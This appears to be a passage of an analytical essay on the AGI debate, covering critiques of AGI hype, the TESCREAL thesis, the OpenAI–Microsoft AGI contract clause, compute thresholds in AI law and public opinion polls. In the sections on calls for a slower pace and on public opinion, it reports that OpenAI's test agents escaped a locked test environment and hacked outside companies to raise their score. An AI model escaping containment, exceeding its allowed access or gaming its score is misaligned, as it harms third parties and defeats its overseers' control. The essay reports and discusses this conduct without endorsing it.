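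Most of this argument would hold even if AGI arrived, because data centres would still produce emissions and nurses would still know things that engineers don't. But AI Now also relies on a technical claim, that models can only reflect, compress and remix what people have already made. It supports this with the AAAI survey, in which 84% of respondents thought neural networks insufficient for AGI. In 2025 it also dismissed FrontierMath as a narrow test of closed questions. Models have since proved results that mathematicians had left open for decades, and if those proofs count as remixing, so does much of human mathematics.

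### How a vague promise survives

Enthusiasm for a new technology usually fades when the product disappoints. In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) tries to explain why enthusiasm for AGI has lasted. He defines "deep hype" as a long-running habit of promising to transform civilisation at an undefined future time, which makes the promise hard to check now.

He identifies nine uncertainties that sustain the promise of AGI. Four are about AGI itself: what it is, what it would be used for, when it will come, and how it would make money. The others are about its effects on government, the economy, rivalry between countries, human survival and ethics. Each leaves room for a new story when an old one fails. A company that promises AGI can change its stated goal from curing disease to discovering energy sources and still be promising AGI, whereas a company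 that fails to deliver a drug with one use, such as insulin, has little else to offer.

Belsunces Gonçalves calls these stories "sociotechnical fictions", imagined technologies that people present with the authority of science. Real results make them more believable, as the 2020 scaling law did once ChatGPT succeeded. AGI has to seem close enough that investors must act now, yet far enough away that nobody has to deliver it. Altman can tell investors that the returns will come once the technology is finished, and tell everyone else that after AGI "the world mostly goes on in mostly the same way". Fear also keeps attention on AGI, and it can create business. Altman co-founded Worldcoin, which sells itself as a way to take part in the economy of the AI age, so he has a product for a problem that OpenAI is helping to create.

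This account plausibly explains how a promise could last for decades without being kept, but it doesn't settle whether AGI is such a promise. Belsunces Gonçalves writes that AGI is a fiction "precisely because it is not technically feasible", although elsewhere he treats its feasibility as controversial. He also describes an "ever-receding" horizon, but the horizon hasn't receded in one of his own examples. In 2011 Shane Legg gave AGI a 50% chance by 2028, and Demis Hassabis's latest forecast is 2028 or 2029. The dates forecast by Altman and Dario Amodei fall between the end of this year and January 2028. "Deep hype" will be a fair description if those dates pass and the companies name new ones or redefine AGI to fit what they have.

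### The TESCREAL thesis

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who used to work at Google, and the philosopher Émile Torres ask why anyone set out to build AGI at all. They find the motive in seven overlapping movements, whose initials spell TESCREAL:

- Transhumanism: people should use technology to enhance their bodies and minds radically.
- Extropianism: the first organised transhumanist movement, which grew up around 1990 and looked forward to "posthuman" minds.
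- Singularitarianism: people will create a superhuman intelligence fairly soon.
- Cosmism: in its modern form, people should spread through space and re-engineer the universe.
- Rationalism: a community, founded by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, that tries to reason and decide better.
- Effective altruism: people should use evidence and reason to do as much good as possible.
- Longtermism: effects on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics.

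Torres, a former longtermist, says in Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence* that the acronym began as shorthand because the two kept having to list the same movements beside the same names. Nick Bostrom is their main example. In *Doing Good in an Age of Big Tech and Declining Democracy*, Crary (2026) recounts that Bostrom joined the Extropians' email list as a graduate student, co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, and coined the term "existential risk" in 2002. She credits him with being the first to formulate longtermism.

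Gebru and Torres trace transhumanism to eugenics, the attempt to improve the human population by controlling who has children. One direct link is Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and became president of Britain's Eugenics Society two years later. Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, lists what they think the seven movements have in common: shared origins and members, visions of utopia and apocalypse, discriminatory attitudes that include a preoccupation with IQ, and great influence in the technology industry. They conclude that these ideologies drive the race to AGI, even though not everyone in the race believes in them.

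On this view, people who fear AGI and people who want it sooner hold closely related beliefs. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, published by Gebru's research institute, DAIR, quotes Torres's judgement that effective altruists and "effective accelerationists" have "more or less identical" visions of the future. The difference between them is how likely they think AGI is to kill everyone.

#### Objections to the grouping

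In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Ozy Brennan accepts that the label reveals shared assumptions an outsider might miss. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research, and the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that delay will lead to deaths, but both assume that human minds aren't unique and that intelligences descended from us should spread across the stars. Brennan objects that Torres treats shared assumptions as a single creed. An effective altruist can worry about AI without being a transhumanist, and many effective altruists give their money to malaria charities.

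Brennan also thinks the real disagreement is about facts. Anyone who believes AI might kill everyone within 30 years has reason to worry, even if they care only about people alive today. Torres's philosophical objections to longtermism don't address that belief.

In *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*, James Hughes and Eli Sennesh, futurists from the political left, compare Gebru and Torres's TESCREAL thesis to a conspiracy theory about a Silicon Valley elite. That seems too harsh, since Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's connections to several of the movements are public. In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of the essay, one commenter says that Gebru and Torres sometimes make misleading claims, but concedes that they are close to a real problem. If the happiness of possible future people counts for enough, a developer could justify putting everyone now alive at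 considerable risk to bring those people about, though the public has never agreed to this.

I think the thesis explains the beginning of the race better than its present state. A few people with unusual beliefs pursued AGI when funding for it was hard to find.

Beliefs about posthumans explain much less now that Nvidia, Meta and others can profit from AI whatever their staff believe. The eugenic origins of those beliefs may be relevant to whether AGI is a good goal, but not to how soon anyone will reach it.

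In their abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reproduces, Gebru and Torres make an argument that doesn't depend on history, which is that nobody can properly test an undefined system for safety. An engineer can test a bridge against the load it has to carry, but nobody can list everything that a system meant for all purposes should and shouldn't do. This is a good reason to prefer systems with a defined use, such as AlphaFold, and the same problem applies to today's general-purpose models.

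### What a motive does to evidence

A motive to exaggerate makes testimony weaker evidence but does not make it false. Suppose someone gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving within three years, then hears an expert predict that it will. A disinterested expert might make that prediction 95% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false. Hearing it would multiply the odds of 1 to 4 by 95/20, raising the chance to 54%. A chief executive who is raising money might make the same prediction 95% of the time if it were true and 80% of the time if it were false. The multiplier would then be 95/80, raising the chance only to 23%.

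If an executive would predict that AGI is near whether or not it is, a reader who put the chance at 20% before hearing the prediction should still put it at 20% afterwards. The critics' case is therefore a reason to give little weight to company announcements and to look at trends, tests and measurements instead. To show that AGI is far off, critics need evidence about the technology.

### Calls for a slower pace

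On 28 July 2026, many AI company employees asked for a way to slow AI development, which they would have little reason to do if AGI talk were only marketing. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reports that their open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", had 1,134 signatories on its first day, all from companies building the most capable models and including Amodei. According to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, they asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary. Their stated reason was that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, according to Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

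A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies to get a better score. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its training. He added that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society could prepare. In September, Amodei also called for slower development.

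The prisoner's dilemma in the Axios headline explains why people might race to build AGI and ask for a limit on its pace at the same time. Each company may prefer that everyone slow down, but it can gain by racing if its rivals slow down, and it falls behind if it slows while they race. A rule that binds all of them would solve this problem. By asking for one, the signatories also contradicted the claim that nobody can stop AGI, which critics accuse the industry of promoting.

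Some people with no product to sell give similar warnings. Alan Turing said in 1951 that we should expect machines to take control at some stage, when there was no AI industry to promote. Yoshua Bengio, who has spent most of his career at a university, has warned about the dangers of advanced AI since 2023. Geoffrey Hinton left Google that year and said he wanted to speak freely about the risks. Brennan points out that even Torres supports a moratorium on AI research. These warnings count against a purely commercial explanation, though a warning about danger is not always a forecast that AGI is near.

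AI Now argues that warnings of catastrophe advertise AI's power, making it seem worth buying and worth keeping from China. Belsunces Gonçalves calls such fears "wishful worries", imagined threats that distract from present problems and let company leaders pose as guardians. Warnings can also serve a company's interests. Willison (2026) notes that, shortly before the letter, Amodei had warned of misuse of AI and called for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation", the practice of training a model on the outputs of a rival's. Such a crackdown might make the world safer, but it would also protect Anthropic from cheaper competitors.

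### Telling sincerity from salesmanship

If optimism and alarm both help sell AI, nothing a company says can count against the marketing explanation. The sacrifices companies make are more informative. The letter's signatories gave up little, because they asked only for the means to slow down later. OpenAI lost time and money by pausing, so its pause is better evidence of real concern, although the company also had a reputation to repair after the break-in. Stronger evidence would be a company supporting a binding rule that hurt it more than its rivals, or holding back a profitable model without a scandal forcing it to.

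Another test is whether staff believe the claims in private, which they wouldn't if the claims were only marketing. Hanna and Bender mention that Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, led chants of "Feel the AGI!" around the office. They cite this as mysticism, which it may be, but it seems sincere. They also cite a leaked agreement in which OpenAI and Microsoft measured AGI by profit. That fits the commercial explanation better, though the lawyers may just have needed something measurable.

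Belsunces Gonçalves says that shifting dates for AGI often reflect funding cycles, but he doesn't compare the dates with funding rounds. If executives regularly predicted earlier dates when they were raising money than when they weren't, that would strongly support the marketing explanation.

None of these tests would refute Gebru and Torres, who think many of the people in the race are true believers. Their explanation predicts that believers will keep their forecasts whatever the evidence. It would be hard to reconcile with forecasters who moved their dates both later after disappointing results and earlier after good ones.

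### How far to trust the people who build AI

Insiders know things that outsiders can't, because they use models months before release and see failed experiments as well as successes. But the public hears only part of what they know. In an open letter, current and former employees said that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns, according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. Companies have less reason to suppress good news, so insiders' public statements probably cover successes more than dangers.

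Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh suggests that optimists are more likely to join AI companies, which would bias forecasts from those companies even if every forecaster were honest. Suppose 1,000 researchers make honest guesses about when AGI will arrive, and the 100 with the earliest dates take jobs at AI companies. Those 100 will largely agree with one another, and their guesses will be too early on average even if the 1,000 guesses are right on average. Agreement among the 1,200 signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" likewise counts for much less than agreement among 1,200 independent people would, since the signatories work at a handful of companies and see much of the same evidence.

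How much trust developers deserve also depends on what they are claiming. A developer who describes what an unreleased model did last week is the best available source, and outsiders can often check the claim within months. Private knowledge helps less with forecasts of AGI, which require judgements about obstacles nobody has overcome. Altman's hope that agents would join the workforce in 2025, for example, proved too optimistic. Developers have no special authority on whether hospitals should hand decisions to AI or whether anyone should build AGI, and AI Now is right that nurses and patients know things developers don't.

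Outside inspectors can make some of the private knowledge public, as METR did at Anthropic. METR doesn't sell models, but its report contains redactions, so readers still have to take part of it on trust.

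## How the dispute affects money, law and public opinion

For almost seven years, Microsoft's contract with OpenAI gave legal force to a claim to have built AGI. Microsoft therefore had less freedom than readers do to discount such a claim.

### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

In 2019 OpenAI needed more money for computing power than it could raise as a non-profit. Microsoft invested $1 billion and supplied computing in return for access to OpenAI's technology. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI's plan to cover its costs by licensing "some of our pre-AGI technologies". Under a clause in the deal, Microsoft could sell what OpenAI built before AGI, but its commercial rights would end once AGI arrived. OpenAI's mission was for AGI to benefit everyone, and the clause kept its biggest investor from controlling AGI.

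The 36-page contract became public in 2026 as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. It defined AGI in almost the same words as OpenAI's charter, according to TechYes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI. Reuters' *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* points out that the definition left much open. It is hard to tell whether a system outperforms people at most valuable work until someone uses it for that work, and laws or ethical worries might keep companies from using even a capable system.

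This was probably an easy concession for Microsoft when AGI seemed remote. But it invested another $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023, as Quartz (2026) reported from the trial, and it built products on OpenAI's models. Microsoft could now lose its rights to the technology if OpenAI declared AGI, and it reportedly worried that OpenAI would do so too early.

#### A definition in dollars

In 2023 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed on a financial test for AGI, which became public in December 2024 when The Information reported on documents that OpenAI had given to investors. Under the test, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had developed systems that could generate the maximum total profits it owed its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Microsoft's share was $93 billion, according to The Deep View. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes the profit test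 as an addition to the definition in OpenAI's charter, so a system would have had to meet both.

The test protected Microsoft, which could not lose the technology until OpenAI had a system that could repay it. But profit is a poor measure of general intelligence. A system that only placed advertisements could pass if it sold well enough, and one that could do everything a person can would fail if cheap rivals kept prices down. The test was also less exact than it looked, because it required the *capability* to generate $100 billion rather than the money itself. Someone would have had to estimate the future profits of a company that was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029.

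#### The expert panel

The companies changed the clause again in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised its for-profit business and Microsoft's stake in it was worth about $135 billion. OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI, so OpenAI could no longer decide alone. The announcement left out who would choose the experts and what evidence they would need. Aguilera Briones argues that anyone judging a definition of AGI should ask who wrote it, who profits from a particular verdict, who can revise the standard and who certifies the result. The panel settled only the last of these questions.

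Several of Microsoft's rights still depended on the panel's verdict. The table compares them with the terms OpenAI (2026) announced the following April, which appear to still be in force.

| Subject | October 2025 terms | April 2026 terms |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, including models built after AGI | Through 2032, but no longer exclusive |
| Selling access to OpenAI's models for use in other software | Only through Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, until AGI | Through any cloud service |
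| Microsoft's access to confidential research methods | Until the panel verified AGI, or through 2030 if that came first | Winding down, except where Microsoft needs them to sell products |
| Share of revenue that OpenAI pays Microsoft | Until the panel verified AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |

Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue was about 20%. If OpenAI had sales of $50 billion a year, Microsoft would receive $10 billion, so a verdict one year earlier would have moved roughly that much between the companies. *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI* (Prior, 2026) reports that Microsoft's actual revenue from OpenAI was $24.1 billion in the year to June 2026, though this covers all their commercial arrangements, not only the revenue share.

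OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called AGI "not a super useful term" in August 2025, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had said that claiming to have reached it would be "nonsensical benchmark hacking", as The Decoder noted. Late that year Altman said on a podcast that "we built AGI" and that people hardly noticed. But in February 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI jointly confirmed that the definition of AGI in their contract was unchanged and that Microsoft still had its exclusive licence.

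#### Amazon and the end of the clause

The joint statement appeared on the day Amazon announced a $50 billion investment in OpenAI. Amazon would pay $15 billion at first and the other $35 billion "when certain conditions are met". The Information had reported that the conditions were an AGI milestone or a move towards selling OpenAI's shares to the public, according to Reuters' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (2026). Outsiders could not check this because Amazon blacked out the milestone in its public filing, as GeekWire found. Amazon had paid the full amount by the end of July, according to Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*, though OpenAI had neither announced AGI nor gone public. Preparing to go public may have been enough, or the companies may have changed the conditions.

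Amazon's deal also strained the Microsoft contract, because OpenAI wanted to sell some of its products through Amazon's cloud service. Microsoft considered legal action before agreeing to the April terms, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026). A person familiar with Microsoft's position told the Financial Times, the newspaper's source, that "we gave up exclusivity in return for certainty". In its announcement, OpenAI does not mention AGI and says only that the revenue share will continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Willison took to mean that the AGI clause was dead.

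So when Greg Brockman spoke of an "AGI era" in September 2026, his words no longer put Microsoft's revenue at risk. Under the October 2025 terms, a formal declaration would have gone to the panel, and Microsoft, with billions of dollars at stake, would have had reason to dispute it. Altman told CNBC after the Amazon deal that AGI was a "near-term thing" and that OpenAI was therefore not making new deals that would end when it arrived.

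### Spending on data centres

Musser says the term "AGI" has steered trillions of dollars in investment. Tom's Hardware reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up 77% on the year before. Much of it is for data centres and chips. Amazon accounted for $200 billion of the total and later raised its plan.

It is harder to say how much of this spending depends on AGI, because companies don't divide their budgets by motive. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has come closest to explaining the bet. In October 2025 he told investors that if superintelligence came early, Meta would be ready for it, and that if it came late, the company could use the extra computing power in its existing business. On this reasoning, the prospect of superintelligence is a reason to build sooner, and Meta's advertising and social media businesses limit the loss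 if it doesn't come.

Cloud companies talk more about existing orders. In January 2026 Microsoft told investors that customers had contracted to buy $625 billion of its services. About 45% of that, or $281 billion, came from OpenAI. OpenAI is also a large customer of Amazon. It agreed to buy another $100 billion of computing from Amazon over eight years on the same day that Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, so some of that investment may return to Amazon as sales.

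These orders are real contracts, and OpenAI needs computing power to serve its existing customers. But it also needs investors, who are paying partly for what its future models might do. If investors stopped believing in AGI, some of the demand that cloud companies cite would disappear. Still, the remaining $344 billion in Microsoft's order book is a good reason to think that much of the construction would continue.

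### "Superintelligence" in public statements and diplomacy

As the contracts stopped referring to AGI, politicians and campaigners talked more about superintelligence. Developers had contributed to this shift. In March 2025 OpenAI said that it no longer expected AGI to be a sudden break and now saw "the first AGI" as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. A gradual change is hard to put in a headline or use as a legal boundary. Altman has since described superintelligence as AI that could do a job such as president of the United States better than a person, a description Reuters considers just as vague.

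In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, published its *Statement on Superintelligence*. The signatories, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, want a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The statement defines superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". This is a much higher standard than most definitions of AGI, so people who disagree about whether today's models are AGI could still sign the statement.

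The definition would be difficult to enforce, because a ban on *development* has to stop a project before anyone can test whether the finished system outperforms people. An inspector would need an earlier sign, such as how much computing power a company was using or what its previous model could do, and the statement doesn't include one.

On 29 September 2026 Donald Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a voluntary "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The Associated Press described it as an agreement for the companies to police themselves, with internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The term "Super Intelligence" makes the accord sound important but has little effect on what it requires. The duties fall on the companies that signed, so they can begin before anyone decides whether a system is superintelligent.

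The same word appeared in diplomacy that week. After Trump met China's president, Xi Jinping, American officials announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said both countries had agreed to the term, Axios reported. In a statement the next day, China called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune, although Beijing also said it valued Washington's use of "super intelligence".

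The United States and China don't need a shared definition of artificial general intelligence to warn each other about accidents, and the vagueness may even have helped them agree to talks. But the lack of a definition would be a problem if they tried to limit what either could build. One government might argue that a treaty covered only systems that beat people at everything, while the other argued that it covered ordinary AI products.

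### Laws with measurable triggers

Other industries have had disputes like the one OpenAI and Microsoft avoided. Reuters compares their clause to catastrophe bonds, which pay investors a high return for bearing the risk of a disaster such as a hurricane. Vague wording in early bonds led to disputes, including a five-year legal fight over a 2008 hurricane. Later bonds use triggers that anyone can observe, such as wind speed at a particular place. When one drug company buys another, the price may similarly depend on whether regulators approve a drug by a certain date.

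The main laws on advanced AI models don't require anyone to decide what counts as AGI. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 covers "general-purpose" models, which can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks. This is closer to defining AGI by generality alone than to defining it by comparison with people. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", and the law presumes that a model has such risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, has a threshold of 10^26 operations. Its strictest duties apply only if the developer also has annual revenue above $500 million.

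A company can calculate the number of operations before training begins. A common approximation is

C = 6 × N × D

where C is the number of operations, N is the number of weights in the model, and D is the number of tokens in its training text. A model with 400 billion weights and 40 trillion tokens would need 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13), or 9.6 × 10^25 operations. That is nearly ten times the European threshold and just below the Californian one. California also counts the computing power that a developer uses to train the model further, which would probably take this one over the line.

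The threshold measures the computing power that goes into a model, not what the model can do. If better algorithms continue to cut the computing power needed for a given ability to a third each year, then after two years a developer could match a model at California's threshold with 1.1 × 10^25 operations, and California's law would not cover the new model. European regulators can change their threshold and designate a model that falls below it. This brings back some of the judgement that a fixed number avoids, but the European law identifies who decides and gives criteria for the decision.

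OpenAI and Microsoft had also used a measurable trigger alongside their vague one. Their October 2025 agreement let Microsoft pursue AGI independently, but if it used OpenAI's technology to do so before AGI was declared, its models would have faced limits on computing power. A lawyer could have checked those limits without asking a panel to decide what counts as intelligence.

### What the public thinks

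Wording matters more in public opinion than in contracts, because survey respondents aren't given a contract's definitions. Some people took the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's test agents as a sign of emerging superintelligence. Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, quoted in The Week, saw "a gross failure of security governance" at OpenAI. People who accept their view will want better security and penalties for the company, while those who see a new kind of mind may want to stop building it.

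Pollsters have mostly asked about AI that surpasses people rather than "AGI". The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, surveyed 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. In that survey, 64% said superhuman AI should not be developed until it is shown to be safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Only 5% supported fast development without regulation. In Britain, YouGov surveyed 2,344 adults in January 2025 for ControlAI, another campaign group, and 60% supported a ban on developing "smarter-than-human" AI.

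Both sponsors campaign for limits on superintelligence, so their questions deserve a close look. Rebecca Johnson's objection to "generally smarter than humans" also applies to "smarter than human", so respondents could have had very different systems in mind. Wording swayed even the AI researchers in the AI Impacts survey, and most of the public has thought about the subject much less. The polls are good evidence that people are wary of systems more capable than themselves. They can't show how many people would oppose a particular model, or would still support a ban if it meant giving up new medicines.

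### Whether talk of AGI crowds out present harms

The AI Now Institute and other critics say talk of AGI distracts from the harm AI already does. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three experiments with 10,800 people in total, they showed some participants headlines about AI causing a catastrophe and others headlines about its immediate effects or its benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. Participants were more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe throughout.

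People can evidently worry about more than one thing when they answer a survey. But the critics' claim is also about lawmakers' time, newspaper space and research money, which are limited in a way that worry is not. A headline in an experiment also influences people much less than years of speeches by company leaders.

Legislatures can act on present and future harms from AI at the same time. The EU's AI Act regulates software that screens job applicants as well as the largest models. In autumn 2025 California passed a law on advanced models and another requiring companies that offer companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Lawmakers might still have done more about present harms if they had heard less about future ones.

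Exaggeration can also directly harm people now, whether or not AGI is near. Gary Marcus describes a "Klarna Effect", named after the Swedish payments company, in which employers boast of replacing staff with AI and later quietly rehire people. In the meantime, workers lose their jobs because someone overestimated the software.

The opposite worry, that people who dismiss AGI delay preparation for it, has less direct evidence behind it. In 2024 Newsom vetoed an earlier, stricter California bill on the largest models, and the state had no such law for another year, but he didn't argue that powerful AI was far off. One of his objections was that the bill singled out models by size and cost, regardless of whether anyone was using them in a risky setting. A stronger reason for concern is that expert forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI's progress on tests, so a government that waited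 for them to agree might start too late.

The two sides' preferred measures are sometimes compatible. Robert Szczerba, a technology executive quoted in The Week, suggests that businesses ask what their systems can do today without supervision, and what evidence would show that the systems' autonomy is growing faster than the controls on them. A company that answered both questions would find some of its present security faults and notice if its systems became much more capable. The two sides compete more directly for research grants and regulators' staff. For example, an official with one vacancy has to choose between an expert on discrimination in hiring and an expert on agents that escape their test environments.
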